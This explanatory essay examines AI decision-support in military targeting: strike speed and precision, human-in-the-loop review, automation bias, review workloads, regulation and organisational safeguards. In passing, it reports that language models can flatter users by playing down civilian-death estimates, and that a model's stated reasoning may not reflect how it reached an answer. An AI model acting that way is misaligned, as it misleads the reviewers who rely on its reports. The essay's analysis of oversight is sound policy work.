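### Speed, precision and the number of strikes

The military's case for AI is strongest on speed. In March it said that advanced tools could turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Speed is much more valuable against a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away before a slower process is finished, than against a fixed building, which will still be there after another day of checking.

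Evidence for greater precision is much weaker. Hegseth called the campaign in Iran the "most lethal and precise" in history, but Central Command would not give an estimate of civilian deaths. A precise missile lands where its operator aims it. The missiles at Minab hit the building at the coordinates they had been given, so the strike was presumably precise. AI can protect civilians only if it also improves the choice of target, for example by detecting that a base has become a school.

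Albergotti compares the debate with the one over self-driving cars, which can have fewer accidents than human drivers, though each accident attracts more attention. He notes that the comparison is limited because automation allows far more strikes. If planners working by hand attacked 1,000 targets with an error rate of 2 percent, and planners using AI attacked 3,000 with an error rate of 1 percent, the number of mistaken strikes would rise from 20 to 30 even though the AI halved the error rate.

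Airwars found that the United States and Israel hit far more sites in the first days of the Iran campaign than in any of their other recent campaigns, and the Wall Street Journal counted more than 3,000 targets, according to The Decoder. A larger opening attack might shorten a war and save lives later, but nobody has shown that this happened in Iran.

The Pentagon could test its claim about precision by recording, for each strike, whether AI was used, whether the strike hit the wrong target and how many civilians died. It would have to compare strikes on similar targets, because a tank in a desert is easier to identify and attack safely than a building in a city. Turse reports that the Pentagon has instead scrapped a records database as part of its cuts to civilian protection.

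## Human judgement in the loop: what it requires

"Human judgement in the loop" means that a person makes, or can at least change, a decision informed by a machine's output. The phrase covers several arrangements, and the protection each gives depends on what the person knows and how long they have to think. US doctrine required a commander to approve the strike on the school in Minab, but that approval did not protect it.

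### Approving, stopping and setting limits

The arrangements differ most in what happens if the person does nothing.

| What the person does | If the person does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action ("in the loop") | The system waits | A commander approves a strike that Maven proposed |
| Watches and can stop the system ("on the loop") | The system acts | A Patriot crew supervises its battery in automatic mode |
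| Sets limits beforehand | The system acts within the limits | SpaceX sets the collision risk at which Starlink satellites move by themselves |

Requiring human approval is the safest choice when delay does little harm, because the system does not act if the reviewer is unsure or enemy jamming cuts the connection. This suits attacks on buildings but not missile defence, where the missile can arrive before the crew decides.

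Letting a person stop the system is faster than requiring their approval, but they have to notice a mistake before the system acts. If an air-defence battery fires 15 seconds after detecting an aircraft, and a trained operator needs 12 seconds to recognise the aircraft as friendly, the operator has three seconds left to press the stop button. A second aircraft appearing at the same moment could take up that time.

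An operator who only sets the limits of an attack has to decide about targets that nobody has seen yet. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes image-recognition software under development that would let operators define a set of targets and a "kill box" to search for them. An operator who orders an attack on any radar in a certain valley before noon needs to know what is in the valley, which might contain a civilian airport with its own radar.

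In practice, a requirement for human approval can become closer to a power to stop strikes. If a commander signs a list of 300 targets and staff can remove entries until launch, the commander has formally approved every strike, but each one goes ahead unless someone objects.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer makes a real decision only if they could have rejected the system's output. To do that, they need time to examine the case, information from outside the system, the competence to interpret it, the authority to overrule the system, and some idea of how often the system is wrong.

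In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, warns that someone who launches an attack based solely on a system's output is acting as a "human rubber stamp". A proper assessment would weigh all the information reasonably available, of which the system's output is one part.

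In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people who repeatedly defer to a system's recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. An agency might not notice this loss until the system failed, when it would most need their judgement.

Reviewers' authority to refuse also depends on how much effort refusing takes. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written justification and a call to a general, reviewers will approve many doubtful cases. Commanders could reverse this by requiring a short written reason to strike and none to hold back.

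How closely a reviewer needs to check a label depends on the system's error rate. A glance may be enough if one label in a hundred is wrong, but an error rate of one in five calls for a full check. The reviewer needs the rate for current conditions, because accuracy can vary with them. Maven's models, for example, did much worse in bad weather than in tests overall. Confidence scores are a poor substitute for this rate, since they can stay high while accuracy falls.

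### Twelve minutes for each proposal

The time available is easy to calculate:

minutes per proposal = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ proposals

If 20 reviewers work for 10 hours on 1,000 proposals, each proposal gets 12 minutes. This assumes nobody takes a break and only one person examines each proposal.

| Change to the example | Minutes per proposal |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Breaks and briefings take a quarter of the shift | 9 |
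| Two people examine every proposal | 6 |
| The system makes 3,000 proposals | 4 |
| All three changes together | 1.5 |

If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the 20 reviewers can check 600 targets in a shift. Their commander can then hire 14 more reviewers, leave the remaining 400 targets for the next day, or accept hurried checks.

Reviewers could also spend more time on the harder proposals. If 800 proposals are easy and take three minutes each, the other 200 can have 48 minutes each. But somebody has to decide which are easy. A fixed building beside a known naval base, with exact coordinates and a long-standing database entry, would probably have been classed as easy.

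Even 48 minutes may be too short to obtain a new satellite picture, because the next pass can be hours away. Reviewers therefore need to be able to put a case on hold until the picture arrives, as well as answer yes or no.

### Whether human approval makes AI warnings safe

The case for relying on approval runs as follows. A system will make some mistakes in its warnings and target proposals, but a person reviews each one, so few mistakes lead to harm. This depends on four premises:

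1. Reviewers can spot the system's errors.
2. They have time to look for them.
3. They will object when they find one, and the objection will count.
4. They tend to go wrong in different cases from the machine.

Human review can miss many errors even when each condition it depends on is usually met. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. For each of the 50, the reviewer has an 80 percent chance of having evidence that would reveal the error. A reviewer who has the evidence has an 80 percent chance of having time to examine it, and one who examines it has an 80 percent chance of objecting successfully. The chance of catching each error is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, and about 24 of the 50 wrong proposals get through.

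**Spotting errors.** Sometimes nothing in the file reveals the mistake. US forces have a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the Minab strike, points out that a legal review starting from an outdated classification would not have exposed the error. Still, people often have information the system lacks. A patrol may have walked past the building last week, or an officer may have a good reason to expect a different kind of attack, as in the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Reviewers are thus more likely to catch a misread image than a wrong record, unless someone gives them a second source on the same site.

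Human judgement requires time, but armies buy these systems largely for speed, and commanders can easily use the time saved to process more targets. Defenders of human approval can answer that commanders control the workload in a planned attack, because they can cap the number of proposals or add reviewers. The crew of an air-defence battery has no such control, so this answer does not apply to them.

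Human judgement requires reviewers who will object when a recommendation looks wrong, but rank, deadlines and automation bias all discourage dissent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that language models can produce answers that users want to hear, for example by playing down an estimate of civilian deaths that would complicate a mission. This gives a reviewer who hopes to approve the strike another reason to do so. Shereshevsky, however, points to broader research on algorithm aversion when the stakes are high, and the results of his own experiment with Israeli personnel fit that research. But participants in an experiment can reject a recommendation without consequences, and nobody has tested how often officers would delay a general's target list on the first day of a war.

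People and image detectors make different mistakes about what is in a picture, but they make the same mistake when both rely on the same faulty record. Suppose the system makes 50 wrong proposals, and reviewers with separate evidence miss 10 percent of them, so 5 get through. If half of the 50 come from errors in a database that the reviewers also consult, all 25 of those get through, along with two or three of the others. The total rises from 5 to about 28. An agency that measures its reviewers' accuracy on ordinary cases will not detect this increase, because it depends on their accuracy on the cases the machine gets wrong.

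The argument also leaves out errors of omission. A duty officer cannot review a launch that the detector missed, so catching these errors requires people to search some of the data without waiting for an alert.

### Training people, slowing down, regulating or automating more

Most participants in the debate want people to stay central and be better prepared. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) recommend practical guidance and training so that users examine a system's output critically. They also recommend international norms, which could be binding or could grow out of military practice. They use the term "decision support" somewhat reluctantly, because such systems sometimes seem to weaken the human role instead of supporting it.

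It is uncertain how much training can achieve. The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, obliges providers of high-risk AI to enable users to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The same doubt applies to a targeting cell, because a lecture on automation bias is easy to give but does not change the analyst's screen or queue.

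Shereshevsky sees a deeper risk in speed and scale, which he has analysed with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University. The laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but do not require it, and armies have often held back, partly because they could not find or strike every target. In his illustration, people identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Better reviewers would not prevent the resulting destruction, because all the targets would be lawful.

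Shereshevsky and Shany therefore consider stricter limits on civilian harm in strikes that use decision-support systems. A strike could be presumed illegal if the expected harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or armies could be allowed to use such systems only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high-value" is hard to define and that a defender might respond by hiding among civilians. A rule that applied only to AI-assisted strikes would also give armies a reason to conceal their use of AI. He also acknowledges that it is unclear whether armies without AI would destroy much less in a bitter urban war.

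Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to regulate decision-support systems much as it regulates weapons. They argue that a system which ranks the targets has already shaped the decision before a commander sees the list. They would have the Pentagon:

- name one person in the chain of command as accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations,
- require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle,
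- keep logs and readable records of the system's reasoning,
- and put the systems through the legal review that applies to a "means or method of warfare".

The ICRC also favours legal reviews of systems that affect how forces use weapons, and wants developers to repeat their tests whenever a system's purpose or function changes. The main difficulty is deciding what the reviews should cover. Maven now handles budgets and logistics as well as targeting, and a weapons-style review of every software update would be slow. Reviewing only the functions that propose targets, rank them or estimate civilian harm would avoid most of that work.

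Two of the memo's proposals could also fail without more staff. If the 20 reviewers in the example had to examine every target at three stages, they would have four minutes for each stage. An officer accountable for a decision made in four minutes may become a scapegoat, while whoever set the pace escapes blame.

Kahn argues that putting a human in the loop creates a false sense of security and can add to the load on people under stress. During catapult launches from US aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots remain responsible but keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make crashes more likely.

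Human review can add more errors than it removes. In a hypothetical case, a system proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. Reviewers catch four of the 20 but also reject 49 of the 980 correct ones, which raises the number of errors from 20 to 65.

| | Wrong targets accepted | Right targets rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| System with reviewers | 16 | 49 | 65 |

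The reviewers have more than tripled the number of errors. In missile defence, the 49 would be real missiles that nobody shot down, and the reviewers would have done terrible damage. If the targets are fixed buildings, the 49 can wait for a second look, and four fewer wrongful strikes may well be worth the delay.

The catapult suits automation because launches are much alike, failures are obvious within seconds, and the Navy can count how often the computer and the pilots make errors. A strike on the wrong building may never come to light, so an army has much weaker evidence for judging whether its software does better than its officers. Kahn wants armed forces to rely on testing, training and well-designed organisations instead of the mere presence of a person, but she does not propose handing over the decision to strike.

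US leaders have pressed for faster automation. In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that autumn. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

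These positions differ on responsibility as well as accuracy. Stop Killer Robots told UN delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. Kahn replies in effect that armed forces already assign responsibility when ships run aground or planes crash, and will write similar rules for autonomous systems. But a ship's captain can train the crew and slow the ship. An officer who can neither test the software nor limit its pace has much less control, so it seems unfair to hold that officer equally responsible.

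### The rules as of December 2026

| Rule | Binding? | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Yes | Yes, because it applies whatever tools the attacker uses |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | Only functions that are part of a weapon system |
| 2023 Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN draft text on autonomous weapons | No, negotiators are still drafting it | No |
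| Statements on nuclear launch decisions | No | Partly |

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that its targets are not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security treats the article as customary law, which binds every country. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. For a fixed building that satellites could easily photograph, using data that is years out of date is difficult to reconcile with this standard, according to Just Security. Failing to verify a target is a separate violation from hitting a civilian building.

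Punishing individuals is harder. The war crime of attacking civilian buildings requires intent under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined either. An officer who attacks a known school is therefore easier to convict than one who never checked. Just Security thought a commander could hardly be liable unless someone had specifically warned of the misclassification. The warnings that CNN later reported were that the intelligence was old, not that the building was a school. US military law offers another route, the offence of dereliction of duty, for which negligence is enough. (The UN mission on Iran took a harsher view.)

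The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a person to approve each strike. The directive permits autonomous weapons, but most need senior officials' approval before development and again before use.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out decision-support systems. They are largely right, though the boundary is odd. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it finds possible targets and presents them to its operator. But if separate software does the same job and sends the coordinates to an ordinary missile, the missile is not autonomous and the software is not a weapon. The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to review the software, although targeting doctrine and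 the laws of war still apply to the people who use it.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It covers military AI in general, including decision support. Governments that endorse it say they will train personnel to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, so its effect depends on how each country implements it.

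The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts at UN talks in Geneva, defines autonomous weapons as those that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon meets this definition even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. A weapon that needs a person to approve each target generally falls outside the definition, as does software like Maven.

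The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and specifies fairly concretely what that requires. States should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. People should be able to switch the weapon off in time, or it should disable itself. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during an attack. States should also take measures against automation bias. Negotiators have agreed to this wording only provisionally, and none of it is final until they agree on everything.

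A review conference in November 2026 gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument over two more years, 2027 and 2028, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference works by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other major powers blocked formal treaty negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the subject. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

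The ICRC wants binding rules but not a ban on every autonomous weapon. In August, one of its experts told Al-Monitor (2026) that prohibitions were essential for weapons that target people and for those whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict. Days after the conference, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

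Governments agree more readily about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control over every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower because it does not cover the information that reaches the leader. A president could satisfy it by making the decision personally, even if it was based on a warning that software produced and nobody checked. An early version of the 2023 Political Declaration repeated the broader pledge, but the final version omitted it.

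The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international group of experts, would go further. Its red lines include keeping AI out of nuclear decision-making altogether, according to HCSS, a research institute in The Hague. This could rule out software that distinguishes a rocket from a forest fire, depending on where decision-making begins. Early-warning operators would be reluctant to give up such software.

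The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic did little to settle these questions. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons conflicted with the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use, since such weapons can be lawful. But neither side's terms would have changed the arrangement in Maven, where Claude helped with analysis and a person formally approved each strike. A contract can require that a person stay involved without ensuring that they have a recent photograph or twelve minutes to study it.

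### Safeguards within the organisation

Dating every record is probably the easiest improvement. The ICRC recommends that interfaces show users how current the underlying data is and let them challenge the output. The date should show when people's use of the site was last observed. A "last reviewed" date can mislead, since US staff had reviewed the Minab entry several times without correcting it.

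An agency can estimate how quickly its records become wrong. If one site in 200 changes from military to civilian use each year, about five of 1,000 records will be wrong after one year and 49 after ten. With this estimate, a commander could set an age limit for records instead of receiving the same general warning about every old one. A record older than the limit should block the strike until someone confirms the target.

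An agency can also have analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as in the aircraft experiments. This mostly helps with questions that a person can answer from the image, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. Doing this for every proposal would take a lot of time, but a sample would take much less. If analysts judge 100 of the 1,000 proposals blind, at ten extra minutes each, they use 1,000 of the 12,000 minutes available, or about 8 percent. If further checks show that the system was wrong in five of the 100, its error rate for the whole batch is probably between 2 and 11 percent. This estimate is rough, but unlike an old laboratory test, it reflects that day's targets and weather.

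A separate checking team can resist pressure better than the people who built the list, if it reports to someone other than the commander with the deadline. It should look for evidence against each target and use other sources, such as public maps, recent images and people who know the area. Five people working for 10 hours could check 150 targets at 20 minutes each. If 50 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, a random sample of 150 would include only about seven or eight of them. The team should therefore concentrate on targets near homes and schools, while still checking a small random sample to find out what it overlooks. It also needs the power to put a strike on hold. The Pentagon has instead cut its civilian-harm staff.

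Investigators can use logs to find bad habits before the next strike, although logs do not stop a strike that is about to happen. A useful log would record what the reviewer saw, how long the file was open, which sources the reviewer consulted and whether anyone objected. If the typical approval took 40 seconds, investigators would have good evidence of rubber-stamping, whatever the written procedure required.

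Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep language models' written reasoning and to buy systems whose reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A model can write a convincing explanation that is not faithful. Until developers can show that the explanations are faithful, a log of the records the model retrieved is better evidence than its account of why it recommended a target.

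Outsiders cannot currently judge how well human oversight works. *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, notes that there is little transparency about how often people reject AI recommendations. Publishing that rate would help, but it can be misleading on its own.

| Per 100 proposals | Wrong proposals | Caught by reviewers | Share of proposals rejected |
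|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| Poor system, careless reviewers | 20 | 2 | 2% |

Both organisations would report that reviewers rejected 2 percent of proposals, even though reviewers in one approved 18 wrong targets and those in the other approved none. Test cases with known errors would reveal the difference, because the careful reviewers would catch every error and the careless ones only a tenth of them.

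Armed forces can reasonably object that publishing detailed error rates, such as a detector's recall in snow or against a certain camouflage net, would help an enemy decide when and where to hide. But the share of planted errors that reviewers catch reveals almost nothing about the sensors, so a government could publish that figure and show the rest to legislators or inspectors with security clearance.
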